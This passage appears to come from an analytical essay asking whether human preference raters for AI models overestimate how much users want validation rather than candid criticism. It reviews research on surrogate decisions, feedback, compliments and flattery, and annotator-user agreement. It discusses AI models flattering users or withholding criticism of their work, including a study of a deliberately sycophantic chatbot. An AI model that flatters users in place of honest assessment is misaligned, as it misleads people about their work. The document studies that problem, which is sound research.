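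Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, examined the mistakes surrogates made when predicting what seriously ill hospital patients wanted. One question was whether the patient would want CPR or an order not to resuscitate, and the other was whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain. Surrogates predicted wrongly in 144 patient-surrogate pairs on the first question and 294 on the second. The wrong prediction matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient in 62.5% of the mistakes about CPR and 88.4% of the mistakes about extending life or relieving pain.

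Because there were only two possible answers, some of these matches must be coincidence. If surrogates' own wishes had been random, about half of the mistakes would have matched them. The 62.5% figure is not far above that, but 88.4% is hard to explain without projection or something like it. Marks and Arkes also left out the correct predictions, so their percentages don't measure how often projection led a surrogate to the right answer.

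Marks and Arkes compared surrogates' predictions with what the surrogates wanted *for the patient*, so the surrogates weren't necessarily assuming that the patient was like them. A son may want his mother revived even though he would refuse CPR himself. If he therefore predicted that she would want CPR, his mistake would be closer to wishful thinking than to social projection. A rater could make the same mistake by deciding which answer would be good for the novelist and then persuading herself that the novelist would like it.

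Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, measured how much people projected their own views onto a relative, across both correct and incorrect predictions. They recruited 90 pairs of relatives among employees, outpatients and companions at a hospital in Riyadh: 30 married couples, 30 parent-child pairs and 30 sibling pairs. Each person sorted 47 statements about the end of life into nine grades of priority, then sorted them again as they thought the relative would. The predicted rankings correlated on average at 0.68 with the person's own ranking and 0.42 with the relative's actual ranking. Adjusting for the person's own views reduced the second correlation to 0.26.

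The predictions were therefore closer to the predictor's own rankings than to the relative's, but projection also made them somewhat more accurate. The drop from 0.42 to 0.26 means that about 38% of the accuracy came from what the two relatives had in common. The remaining 0.26 suggests that people knew something particular about their relative, though not much. The design may exaggerate projection, because everyone ranked the statements for themselves first and had those answers fresh in mind when they predicted. The participants were also healthy and fairly young, with an average age of 35.

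Their confidence in deciding for the relative averaged 3.35 on a scale from 0 to 4, but it correlated only weakly (0.18) with their adjusted accuracy. Married couples were the most confident, but siblings were the most accurate about which treatment outcomes the other would find acceptable, at 67%, compared with 55% for couples and 35% for parents and children. In the Swiss data, more than 80% of respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well, and they were right more often than respondents who felt less sure.

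### Predicting one thing and choosing another

A surrogate may correctly predict what a patient would choose and still decide differently. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 British adults in relationships to imagine a fatal illness and a burdensome treatment. The treatment might restore the patient's health, or it might leave the patient bedbound or unaware. The researchers varied its chance of success from 90% down to 10% in ten-point steps to find where each person switched from accepting to refusing. Participants chose for themselves, chose on their partner's behalf, and predicted what their partner would choose, in random order.

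Participants predicted that their partners would switch at about the same point as they would themselves, and the 1.9-point difference was not statistically significant. But when they decided on the partner's behalf, they accepted chances 4.8 points lower than they thought the partner would accept, and 6.7 points lower than they would accept for themselves. On average, people gave their partners treatment at odds they expected the partners to refuse. The researchers didn't ask the partners, so we don't know whether the predictions were right. Participants who had discussed the subject felt they knew their partner's wishes better, but they were no more likely to follow their prediction.

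In their 2020 study, Batteux and colleagues interviewed 12 older couples in Nottinghamshire after a similar task. Nobody had told the participants to apply substituted judgment, yet almost all said they had meant to do what their partner wanted. Once they became unsure what that was, other considerations came in, including a wish to give the partner a better chance of living. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* sets out four perspectives from Tunney and Ziegler's theory that a surrogate can take:

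- what the other person would choose;
- what the other person ought to choose;
- what the surrogate would choose in the other person's place;
- what suits the surrogate.

Some surrogates openly reject the standard. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had been surrogates about software that predicts a patient's wishes. Five said they wouldn't use it, because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

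A rater may likewise guess correctly that the novelist wants the truth about her chapter, but still choose the gentler answer because choosing the truthful one would feel cruel. Teaching the rater what users want wouldn't change her choice, since she already knows.

### Patients who have no answer to predict

All of these studies treat the patient's answer as the correct one. A chapter summary from the American Bar Foundation (2014) compares them to the *Newlywed Game*, a television show in which couples guessed each other's answers. It criticizes researchers for assuming that patients' preferences are knowable and that "time stands still". People often can't imagine how they would cope with a disability, and their wishes change with their health. Some bioethicists argue that a sizable minority of people have no preference about such treatments, and that many others would exercise their autonomy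 by trusting their family's judgment.

If some patients have no settled preference, even a perfect surrogate can't predict all their answers. Suppose that 70% of patients have a firm view and the other 30% answer as if by tossing a coin. The most accurate surrogate imaginable would then be right in

$$0.70 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.30 = 0.85$$

of cases. A result of 68% looks better against a ceiling of 85% than against 100%. These shares are invented, and surrogate studies that ask patients only once can't show where the ceiling is.

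Surveys support part of the objection. In *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity*, Rid, Wesley and colleagues (2014) asked patients what mattered to them if they lost the ability to decide, and found that no single goal had a clear majority. They advise doctors to record how patients want decisions made as well as which treatments they want. According to *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a 2026 review, more than half of the patients studied favored having a surrogate decide. Most older Korean and Japanese adults preferred to leave medical decisions to their family, while Western patients leaned more towards deciding alone or jointly.

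But people do care about some outcomes. In a national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite in their 2007 paper, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Some of the trust in relatives may also rest on a mistake. Among the patients in *Substituted judgment*, 87% expected their family to represent their wishes accurately, though only 16% had ever discussed resuscitation with the relative concerned. Someone who leaves a decision to her daughter because she believes her daughter knows her wishes still cares about those wishes.

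AI users may also lack preferences. Our novelist may not know whether she wants praise or criticism until she has read both answers, and she may change her mind the next day. The argument from trust is weaker for her because she didn't choose the rater, has no relationship with them, and probably doesn't know they exist.

### From relatives to raters

Raters see only a prompt, while relatives have known the patient for years, so raters should be less accurate, though the gap may be smaller than it seems. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and a rule based on the average American predicted patients' wishes as well as people who knew them did. Many of relatives' correct predictions seem to be ones that a well-informed stranger would also make.

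Raters resemble physicians more than relatives, since physicians know many cases but often know little about the person. Shalowitz and colleagues say that several studies found physicians less accurate than relatives. Raters may also lack the shared background that accounted for about 38% of the relatives' accuracy in Riyadh. A contractor and a customer from different countries and professions have less in common than two siblings, so the rater's own taste is a worse guide to what the customer wants.

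In other respects, raters have the easier job. A relative has to imagine a coma and what the patient thinks about it, often without ever having heard the patient mention the subject. A rater can read the user's request in the user's own words, alongside the two complete answers. If the prompt says "be brutal", the rater knows more about that wish than most of the relatives in *Substituted judgment* knew about the patient's wishes on resuscitation. The user's preference should also be steadier than the patient's, because it concerns two existing texts rather than a future illness, and this increases the maximum accuracy a rater could reach.

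Raters have less at stake than relatives, which could make their judgments better or worse. A son who can't bear to lose his mother has a reason to believe she would want to live, but a rater has no comparable attachment to the novelist. This should reduce the kind of error that Marks and Arkes measured. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that real surrogates, who are stressed and grieving, do worse than those in hypothetical studies, and raters avoid that problem too. But a person deciding about a ventilator will think hard, while a rater with a long queue may spend a minute on each pair, and hurried people rely more on their own point of view.

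Raters also judge far more cases than any relative does. This practice would help if users told them when they were wrong, but users normally don't. Experience without such feedback may not help. In Sulmasy's 1998 study, surrogates who had experience with life-sustaining treatment had 0.41 times the odds of predicting correctly that other surrogates had. One possible reason is that the experienced surrogates had formed strong views of their own.

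The relatives' lean towards treatment is the finding that applies least well to preference raters. It seems to come at least partly from wanting somebody to live, and nothing in a comparison of two chatbot answers corresponds to that. Validation could count as the protective choice because it spares the user's feelings, but so could candor, because it saves the novelist from sending out a weak first chapter. A rater's choice between them will depend on what she believes people want to hear about their work, which the hospital studies didn't examine.

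## Experiments on how much people think others want criticism and praise

In a few psychology experiments, people guess how much someone else wants to hear about a mistake or will enjoy a compliment. This is closer to what a rater does than guessing about ventilators, as the relatives in the hospital studies did. People underestimate both how much others want criticism and how much they enjoy compliments. Only the first finding fits the suggestion that raters overestimate users' wish for validation.

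### A smudge of chocolate

*“Just Letting You Know . . .” Underestimating Others’ Desire for Constructive Feedback* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022) begins with a field test on a university campus. Over three lunchtimes, a researcher with an obvious mark on her face (red marker, chocolate or smeared lipstick) gave students a short survey, first asking several questions aloud so that they had to look at her. Of 212 students, 155 later said they had noticed the mark, but only four of those 155 (2.6%) had told her about it. The other 57 said they hadn't noticed, which the researchers found hard to believe.

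When the students explained why they had kept quiet, 37% of their comments were about themselves, such as not wanting to seem rude, and 40% were about the researcher's feelings. Only 3% mentioned that speaking up might help her. Yet when the students rated how much a person would want to be told about such a mark, their average was 5.73 on a scale from 1 to 10, close to the midpoint.

This test shows that people keep quiet, but not that they misjudge what others want, because nobody asked the people with chocolate on their faces. In the five experiments that followed, with 1,984 participants in all, researchers asked both the people who could give feedback and the people who would receive it.

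### Givers and receivers

In Experiment 1, 721 adults who had recently worked full time each imagined three of ten situations at work in which someone had a problem. Some problems were minor, such as a sweat stain or a mispronounced name. Others were more serious, such as interrupting a client or sending rude emails. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to be a "giver", who had noticed a colleague's problem, or a "receiver", who had the problem. Givers estimated how much the colleague wanted to be told, from 0 to 10, and receivers said how much they themselves would want to be told.

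Givers' estimates averaged 6.16 and receivers' answers averaged 7.66. The gap of 1.5 points is about half a standard deviation ($d = 0.49$), which psychologists call a medium effect. It was statistically significant in eight of the ten situations, the exceptions being ripped pants and food in the teeth. (The main test treats each person's three answers as if three different people had given them, which overstates its certainty. But even if everyone had given the same answer three times, the test statistic would only have fallen from 11.4 to about 6.6, which is still far beyond chance.)

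The gap was 0.8 points for the minor problems and 2.2 points for the serious ones. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Abi-Esber suggests that people may have been especially wrong about the serious problems because raising them feels more like personal criticism. If so, a rater may misjudge how much feedback is wanted more for the novelist's chapter than for a spelling mistake.

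The gap was about 1.3 points when participants imagined the colleague as a stranger, and it wasn't reliably different for acquaintances or close friends. Knowing someone well didn't help much here or in the hospital studies of surrogates.

Because the researchers assigned the roles at random, the givers' own tastes must have been about the same, on average, as the receivers'. If givers had simply asked themselves "would I want to know?", they would also have averaged about 7.66. They averaged less, so something other than their own taste lowered their estimates. In the model of a rater's guess, this looks like a mistaken belief about other people, which more ratings wouldn't correct.

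People don't always act as they predict they would in imagined situations. Givers in Experiment 1 rated their own likelihood of speaking up at 6.34 out of 10, but on campus one student in 39 did so. In Experiment 2, the researchers therefore asked 398 people to recall a real occasion when they or somebody else had done something badly without realizing it. Givers estimated the other person's wish to be told at 5.43, while receivers rated their own at 7.28. Givers who had kept quiet gave lower estimates (4.40) than those who had spoken up (5.96).

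But these givers and receivers were remembering different events. The givers who kept quiet may sometimes have been right that the other person didn't want to know, so part of the gap may come from the occasions people picked. (The researchers give this experiment's effect size as 0.60 in one place and 0.30 in another. The averages imply about 0.6. The smaller figure also appears on Abi-Esber and colleagues' 2020 poster, so it is probably left over from an earlier analysis.)

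In Experiment 3, 50 pairs of friends, roommates or romantic partners joined a video call. One member of each pair thought of a real criticism of the other, such as "taking too long to get ready", and then delivered it. Beforehand, 86% of receivers said they would choose to hear the criticism, while 48% of givers said they would choose to give it.

The table gives the average estimates and answers from all five experiments. The scale ran from 0 to 10, except in Experiment 5, where it started at 1.

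| Experiment | Situation | Givers' estimate | Receivers' answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagined problems at work | 6.16 | 7.66 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Remembered mistakes | 5.43 | 7.28 | 1.85 |
| 3 | Live criticism between people who are close | 5.18 | 6.98 | 1.80 |
| 4 | Remembered mistakes that nobody mentioned | 4.21 | 7.80 | 3.59 |
| 5 | Speech contest, before the practice speech | 5.24 | 7.25 | 2.01 |

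### The speech contest

Experiment 5 is the closest to judging someone's work. The researchers paired up 204 students, and one member of each pair gave a speech on how to succeed in college. The other watched a practice version, took notes under headings such as eye contact and pace, and gave advice before the final speech. The best speaker in the contest would win \$50 and that speaker's partner \$25, so the partners had a reason to give useful advice.

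Before the practice speech, givers underestimated the speaker's desire for feedback by 2 points. After they had watched the speech and written their notes, the gap was half as large, with givers estimating 6.67 and speakers reporting 7.68. Speakers wanted the feedback somewhat more as it approached, but givers had raised their estimates by much more.

A preference rater doesn't have to imagine what criticism might contain, because one of the two answers shows it. If the givers' estimates improved because they could see something specific and useful to say, a rater should make a smaller error than someone imagining a colleague's rude emails. But the gap remained even among people who had just written a page of notes.

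The researchers also measured whether the feedback helped. Three judges, who didn't know which speeches were practice versions, scored 88 pairs of recordings. Speakers improved by a larger percentage if they received more constructive comments, meaning comments about something specific they could do better ($r = 0.23$). The amount of positive feedback had no significant relationship with improvement ($r = -0.08$).

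The abstract claims that less constructive feedback "resulted in" less improvement, which is too strong. Weak practice speeches drew more constructive comments, but they also had more room to improve, and some were presumably weak by bad luck and would have improved anyway. Abi-Esber and colleagues warn in their discussion that these results are only correlations.

### Whether receivers really want what they say they want

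Receivers may exaggerate how much they want criticism, because saying they want it sounds mature. They may also sincerely expect to appreciate it and then resent it when it comes. In either case, the givers' lower estimates might have been right.

Abi-Esber and colleagues took this objection seriously, and the contest gives them their best reply. Speakers expected the feedback to be worth 7.24 out of 10 to them, and afterwards they rated it at 7.55. They had also expected to feel more uncomfortable than they did. In Experiment 3, receivers' ratings of the feedback's value didn't change significantly after they heard it. (The text describes a slight rise, but the averages it gives went from 7.09 down to 6.61.)

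So people don't seem to regret hearing criticism, at least a few minutes later in a friendly experiment. A harder test would let them refuse it. The receivers in Experiment 3 only said what they would choose if they could, and nobody gave up anything to hear or avoid the criticism. An AI user faces more temptation, since she can pick the flattering answer with one click and never think about it again. Users' choices between two answers they can both see are a different kind of evidence.

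### Why givers guess too low

The researchers considered several explanations. Givers may fear an awkward conversation or a damaged friendship, and persuade themselves that the other person would rather not know. They may also overestimate how uncomfortable the receiver will feel, or fail to see how useful the information would be.

To compare these explanations, the researchers looked for mediators, or steps through which one thing affects another. If givers underestimate how much receivers want feedback because they undervalue it, the difference in perceived value should account for part of the gap. In Experiment 1, it accounted for 0.71 of the 1.5 points, while the difference in expected discomfort accounted for only 0.08. In Experiment 4, the figures were 2.03 and 0.16 out of 3.59 points. The results were less clear in the contest, where value accounted for 0.43 of the 2 points and discomfort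 for 0.38, though the researchers still describe the support for value as stronger.

Value was also the only consideration that predicted givers' estimates in every experiment. Fear of harming the relationship predicted them in Experiments 1 and 2 but not reliably in Experiments 3 and 5. Givers overestimated receivers' discomfort in Experiments 1, 4 and 5, underestimated it in Experiment 2, and got it about right in Experiment 3, so these experiments don't establish that people generally exaggerate how much criticism hurts.

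This kind of analysis gives limited evidence about causes. The questions about value were about how helpful the information would be and how grateful the person would feel, which is close to asking whether the person wants it, so we would expect the answers to correlate. Experiment 4 is better evidence because the researchers changed what givers were thinking about.

### Changing what givers think about

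Experiment 4 had 561 participants after exclusions. As in Experiment 2, receivers recalled their own mistakes and givers recalled somebody else's, but this time they recalled only occasions when nobody had said anything. The researchers randomly divided the givers into three groups.

The first group estimated how much the other person had wanted to know, and their estimates averaged 4.21. Before making the same estimate, the second group imagined having made the mistake themselves, wrote down how they would feel, and rated how much they would have wanted someone to tell them. Their estimates averaged 5.75. The third group imagined that someone else, "Person B", had given the feedback while they were out of the room, and their estimates averaged 5.06. Receivers rated their own wish to know at 7.80.

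Taking the receiver's perspective therefore closed about 43% of the gap, and handing the task to Person B closed about 24%. The starting gap may be too wide, because everyone in the giver groups was told to pick an occasion when they decided to keep quiet. All three groups had the same instruction, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them.

The perspective-taking exercise was really an invitation to project. It asked people what *they* would want just before asking what the other person wanted, and people who have just written down an 8 for themselves may feel odd writing a 4 for somebody else. But projection moved their estimates in the right direction, as it did for the rater with a mistaken stereotype of users. (Perspective-taking has a mixed record in other tests, which needs a separate discussion.)

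The Person B group is the most relevant to AI because a preference rater is in almost the same position. The assistant delivers the criticism, and the rater stays anonymous and never sees the novelist's reaction. About three-quarters of the gap remained in this group, which suggests that fear of awkwardness isn't the main reason people underestimate the wish for criticism, and that raters may underestimate it too. However, these participants still expected some discomfort (4.45 out of 10, compared with 6.91 in the first group), and a real rater may feel less.

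Anonymity does not stop raters from undervaluing criticism. A rater may read feedback telling a novelist that her story really begins on page nine, think "fair point, but she'll be crushed", and not realize that she wanted to know this.

Raters may make a smaller error, however. Abi-Esber and colleagues chose situations where the person didn't know about the problem, could fix it and would benefit from fixing it. The person also hadn't asked for comments, except in the contest, where feedback was part of the arrangement. The novelist, by contrast, has pasted in a chapter and asked for an opinion, so a rater would have to disregard her request to conclude that she doesn't want one.

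### Whether to trust these data

The paper's fourth author is Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School. Poets&Quants' *Harvard Strips Tenure From HBS Superstar Prof Francesca Gino* (2025) reports that a three-person committee investigated some of her other work for 18 months and concluded that she was responsible for research misconduct. In June 2023 Harvard placed her on leave and asked for four articles to be retracted, according to Many Co-Authors, a website some of her co-authors set up to report where the data in her papers came from. The feedback paper was not one of the four. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that Harvard's governing board revoked her tenure and ended her employment in May 2025.

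Gino denies wrongdoing and sued Harvard. In November 2026, a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims but stressed that he had not decided whether she committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*).

The feedback paper's author note lists Gino in a supporting role in developing the ideas and writing, and Abi-Esber in a lead role in the analysis and investigation. Gino's three co-authors state on *Living #5*, the Many Co-Authors page about this paper, that she took no part in collecting or analyzing the data for any of the studies. They say they found the raw data for every study and that their internal audit turned up nothing that would affect how to interpret the results.

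This is reassuring, but it isn't an independent check, because the researchers audited their own paper. The organizers of Many Co-Authors, one of whom co-wrote the paper, say on the site that they haven't vetted the answers people submit. The researchers did register their hypotheses and analyses in advance for all five experiments, and they posted their data so that others can look for problems.

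A replication by another team would be more useful than any audit, but none seems to have appeared. Transparent Replications' *Report #7* describes a successful replication of a related study, in which people underestimated how much their acquaintances would appreciate hearing from them. This makes it more plausible that people generally underestimate what others would like from them, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for criticism.

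### Honesty and well-meant lies

Levine and Cohen (2018), in *You Can Handle the Truth*, reached a similar conclusion about honest conversation. In one experiment, described in Chicago Booth's *Why we should teach people how to lie*, they asked some participants to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days. In another, participants honestly answered personal and potentially difficult questions with someone close to them, and in a third, they gave someone close to them negative feedback. UChicago News' *People can afford to be more honest than they think* reports that across the experiments, honesty was more pleasant and better for people's connection with others than they had expected. Listeners also minded less than the speakers had feared. Abi-Esber and colleagues report that the close partners found the conversations more enjoyable and meaningful than those who began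 them had predicted.

These results apply to raters less directly than the feedback experiments do. Much of the error in the predictions of Levine and Cohen's participants was about how an honest conversation would feel and how it would affect a relationship, but raters don't talk to the user or have a relationship with them. The belief that people can't take the truth might still carry over, if raters hold it about strangers as well as about their friends.

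Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, accept that candid feedback can help people grow and feel closer, but say that honesty can do harm when it hurts someone needlessly, as when you tell a friend that you dislike her present. In such cases a kind lie may protect the relationship. Unlike the friend, who can't do anything useful with the information, the novelist can still rewrite her chapter. If her book had been printed last week, telling her that it starts on the wrong page might be more like telling the friend about the present.

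*Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) examines lies that people tell for another person's supposed good. People appreciated a lie when it plainly left them better off. They resented it when the liar had to guess what was good for them, partly because they thought the liar had misjudged what they wanted. A rater who picks the admiring answer to protect the novelist is making this kind of guess, though she isn't telling the lie herself.

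Users may never show that resentment in their ratings, because a person can only object to a well-meant lie if she finds out about it. A novelist who receives warm praise for a weak chapter will probably just be pleased. Her thumbs-up would record how she felt about the answer, but it would be little evidence of whether she would have accepted being misled.

### People also underestimate how much others like praise

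The experiments so far make it plausible that raters undervalue criticism, but people make a very similar mistake about praise. Boothby and Bohns (2021) and Zhao and Epley (2021) both found that people underestimate how much others appreciate their compliments. Zhao and Epley's participants wrote sincere compliments and expected the recipients to feel less happy and more awkward than the recipients really did.

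Abi-Esber and colleagues cite both papers and group their own result with them and with findings that people underestimate how much others appreciate gratitude and honesty. This suggests that people may underrate the value of nearly anything they could offer another person. If so, the low estimates in the feedback experiments are weak evidence about criticism in particular, and a rater might undervalue both answers.

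In a comparison, what matters is the difference. Let $V$ be how much the user wants the praise in one answer and $C$ how much she wants the criticism in the other, and let $\hat V$ and $\hat C$ be the rater's guesses. The user's preference for the validating answer is $V - C$, so the rater's error about it is

$$(\hat V - V) - (\hat C - C)$$

Suppose the rater underestimates how much people want criticism by 1.5 points and how much they want praise by 1 point. Her error is $-1 + 1.5 = +0.5$, so she leans too far towards validation. If she underestimates praise by 2 points instead, her error is $-2 + 1.5 = -0.5$, and she leans too far towards candor. These numbers are invented. Real ones would be hard to get because the feedback and compliment experiments used different people, situations and questions, so we can't subtract one set of results from the other.

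The error about criticism may be more likely than the error about compliments to persist among anonymous raters. Zhao and Epley traced part of the error about compliments to people's doubts about how well they would word them. That part should shrink for raters, because the model has already written the compliment. The error about criticism seems to come more from undervaluing the information, which raters can still do. This slightly favors the view that raters lean towards validation, but nobody has tested these explanations on raters.

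Research on flattery suggests the opposite, and here being an outsider makes the rater a worse judge of what the user wants. Gordon's (1996) meta-analysis of research on ingratiation found that flattery improves the target's opinion of the flatterer more than it improves onlookers' opinions. Vonk's *Self-serving interpretations of flattery* (2002) also found that targets like the flatterer more than observers do, and attributed this largely to vanity. We want to think well of ourselves, so we are inclined to believe that people who flatter us mean it.

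A preference rater who reads that the novelist's prose is luminous gets no pleasure from the compliment, because the prose isn't hers, and she may even find it embarrassing. If she picks the answer she would find more convincing, she will probably reward flattery less than the novelist would. She may do better if she asks herself what the novelist would like, but she still has to imagine a pleasure she isn't feeling, and the compliment experiments suggest that people underestimate it. On this evidence, replacing third-party ratings with users' own ratings could produce a more flattering assistant.

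The flattery studies have their own weaknesses as evidence about AI. They mostly measured how much people liked the flatterer, but people can like a flatterer and still want an honest opinion. In many of the studies, onlookers could see that the flatterer had something to gain, such as a favor from a boss. A rater may not suspect a chatbot of wanting anything, and would then have less reason than those onlookers to discount its praise.

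### Which kinds of validation the experiments cover

"Validation" covers several things an assistant might do for the novelist, and the experiments bear on them very unevenly.

| Form of validation | What the assistant might do | Closest evidence | People's usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence about faults | Not mention that the story starts too late | Feedback experiments | They underestimate how much others want to know |
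| Praise | Admire the prose | Experiments on compliments and flattery | They underestimate how much others enjoy it |
| Agreement on facts | Accept a wrong date in the chapter | Slips at work in Experiment 1 | They underestimate how much others want correction, at least of slips |
| Approval of conduct | Tell her she was right to insult her editor | Rude emails and aggressive questions in Experiment 1 | They underestimate how much others want to know, if the behavior was unintended |

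The first two rows are compatible, because an answer can include both praise for the prose and the criticism that the story starts on page nine. The evidence suggests that the novelist would welcome both more than a stranger expects. The givers in the speech contest mixed praise and criticism without being told to, making on average 5.5 positive comments and 3.9 negative ones. A rater who has to choose between pure praise and pure criticism faces a choice that most people giving feedback would avoid. Companies could learn more about what raters believe by showing them pairs of answers that contain the same praise, with criticism added to only one.

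These experiments are weaker evidence about agreement on facts. Experiment 1 included errors in a report and a client's name that someone kept mispronouncing. People mostly want to know about mistakes like these, but they also have little invested in them. Someone who asks an assistant to confirm a political belief, or a theory about why her book didn't sell, may feel differently about being corrected, and participants in these experiments never had to predict how such a person would feel.

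The evidence is weaker still for approval of conduct. The person with the rude emails didn't know that they sounded rude. People who ask an assistant whether they were right to insult an editor usually know what they did, and some ask because they already suspect the answer. They may want the truth or reassurance, and it may be too late to do anything about the insult. Their situation therefore lacks two of the conditions that Abi-Esber and colleagues built into their experiments, that the person doesn't know about the problem and can still fix it. A rater could overestimate or underestimate how much such a person wants approval.

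## Studies that compare outside raters with the users themselves

No published study seems to have directly tested whether third-party raters of AI answers overestimate how much users want validation. A simple test would have users choose between a validating and a candid answer to their own questions, and have raters predict each choice. If raters predicted the validating answer more often than users chose it, they would be overestimating.

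*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) makes part of this comparison. In the study, 1,500 people made a range of decisions, often after discussing them with a chatbot. They found a deliberately more sycophantic version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. The study also surveyed 249 researchers, but asked them to predict people's decisions, not how much people would like the chatbots. About 82% expected the standard chatbot to push people further in the direction they were already leaning, but on average it did the opposite.

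Research on emotional support between humans includes another part of the experiment, asking outsiders about validation. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had outsiders read replies to people who had shared a personal problem. The outsiders rated on a seven-point scale how far each reply "would make the discloser feel validated", and answered similar questions about feeling understood or accepted. Communication experts agreed with one another fairly well on these questions (average kappa 0.60). That agreement shows how similarly the experts read the replies, but not whether they were right about how the disclosers felt. How validated a reply made someone feel also differs from how much validation they wanted.

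Other studies compare outsiders' ratings with users' own ratings of something broader, usually satisfaction. They can show how accurately outsiders judge users' views in general and whether outsiders tend to overestimate how satisfied users are.

### Rereading somebody else's search

The most detailed comparison is *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024). Conversational search means looking for information by chatting instead of typing keywords. Over 45 days, 51 students and staff at a university brought their own questions to a chat service. The researchers didn't think any existing system was good enough, so 25 people imitated an AI assistant, searching the web for answers. After each conversation, the user rated every turn and then the whole conversation from 0 to 4.

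Nine outside annotators, in groups of three, then rated conversations they had not taken part in. The researchers told them to put themselves in the user's role as far as possible. OpenAI gave its labelers a similar instruction. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 159 conversations and 682 turns.

The median of three annotators' ratings matched the user's rating of a whole conversation 33% of the time. Many of the mismatches were between 3 (satisfied) and 4 (highly satisfied), and merging those two grades raised agreement to 62%. For single turns, agreement was 39% before merging and 68% after.

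People may use a rating scale differently, so Chu and colleagues also took pairs of conversations that the same user had rated differently and checked whether the annotators preferred the same one as the user. The annotators agreed with the user in 71% of pairs when the researchers merged the three annotators' ratings before comparing, and in 77% when they worked out each annotator's preference first. This is closer to a preference rater's task, but a preference rater compares two answers to one question, while these were whole conversations that might be about different subjects.

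When all three annotators gave a conversation the same grade, the user had given that grade 62% of the time. When two agreed and one dissented, the user's grade matched the pair's 48% of the time, the dissenter's 37% of the time, and neither 15% of the time. In these split cases, a majority vote therefore discards a grade that matches the user's about three-quarters as often as the one it keeps.

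### What discussion added

The three annotators' first ratings agreed so little that the researchers had them revise. In the first round, the annotators reconsidered their ratings knowing only that the group had disagreed. In the second, they saw one another's original ratings and had to write down why they kept or changed their own. Finally, they met to talk through their disagreements and almost always reached a consensus.

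The table follows their ratings of whole conversations. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Stage | Agreement among annotators (Fleiss' kappa) | Exact match with the user | Same preference as the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | −0.13 | 33% | 71–77% |
| After a second look | 0.18 | 31% | 69–72% |
| After seeing each other's ratings | 0.40 | 36% | 68–74% |
| After discussion | 0.96 | 35% | 71–72% |

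The annotators' agreement with one another rose from slightly worse than chance to almost perfect, but their agreement with the users hardly improved. The researchers also tried an alternative that took less work than the meeting, in which a senior annotator read the written reasons and settled the rating. These ratings matched the user's 38% of the time.

Discussion did help on one test, which used only pairs in which the user had been satisfied with one conversation and dissatisfied with the other. The annotators' ratings picked out the satisfying conversation 65% of the time before they revised anything and 69% after the meeting. The users' own ratings of single turns picked it out at least 86% of the time. That figure is probably inflated, because users rated all the turns just before they rated the conversation and may have tried to be consistent.

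I think the reason discussion did so little is simple, or rather, that it would be surprising if it had done more.

All three annotators had the same transcript. They could persuade each other about how to read it, but none of them could tell the others how patient the user was or what she already knew. Disagreement among their first ratings had also been a useful sign that the user's view was hard to guess, and the meeting removed that sign.

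OpenAI chose labelers partly because they agreed with its researchers. A company could raise agreement further through training and discussion, which would make the labels more consistent but not necessarily more informative about its users.

### Thirty-three large gaps

Chu and colleagues looked closely at 33 conversations in which the user's rating and the annotators' differed by at least two grades. Adding up the paper's breakdown, the user was the less satisfied party in 29 of them and the annotators in four. The users' reasons were:

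| Why the user gave a low rating | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Answers too short to be useful | 8 |
| Answers too long | 3 |
| Answers barely relevant | 2 |
| Answers one-sided and subjective | 2 |
| Replies too slow | 2 |
| Tone too aggressive | 1 |
| Information out of date | 1 |
| Answers badly organized | 1 |
| No clarifying questions | 1 |
| No reason given | 8 |

The annotators evidently missed a good deal of dissatisfaction. Some of it would have been hard to detect, because people reading a transcript don't experience slow replies and may not know what the user meant to do with an answer, which determines whether it is too short. But annotators also overlooked outdated information and an aggressive tone, which are visible in the transcript.

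The 29-to-4 split exaggerates how one-sided the errors were. If the annotators give a 3, the user can be at most one grade happier but up to three grades less happy. A large gap with the user happier is possible only when the annotators give 2 or less. So if most conversations went reasonably well, even unbiased annotators would produce large gaps mostly in one direction. The paper doesn't report the average ratings that would show how much of the split this explains.

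Even if annotators do tend to overestimate satisfaction, that wouldn't show they thought users wanted validation. Most of the listed complaints are about usefulness, and none is about flattery or too much agreement. The complaint about an aggressive tone came from someone who presumably wanted gentler treatment than the annotators thought necessary. An assistant also has few opportunities to validate people who are looking up facts or asking for a book recommendation.

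Overestimating how much the novelist would like both answers by the same amount wouldn't change which one a preference rater picks, either. Her choice shifts towards validation only if she overestimates more for the admiring answer than for the blunt one.

That could happen even if raters had no beliefs about what users want. Two warm sentences about a chapter are pleasant to read but give the novelist almost nothing to use. A rater might see a polite answer and no sign of trouble, as the annotators apparently did with the short answers, while the novelist is disappointed. To test this, somebody could sort the conversations in Chu and colleagues' data by how much the assistant agreed with or praised the user.

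### Guessing a stranger's taste in films

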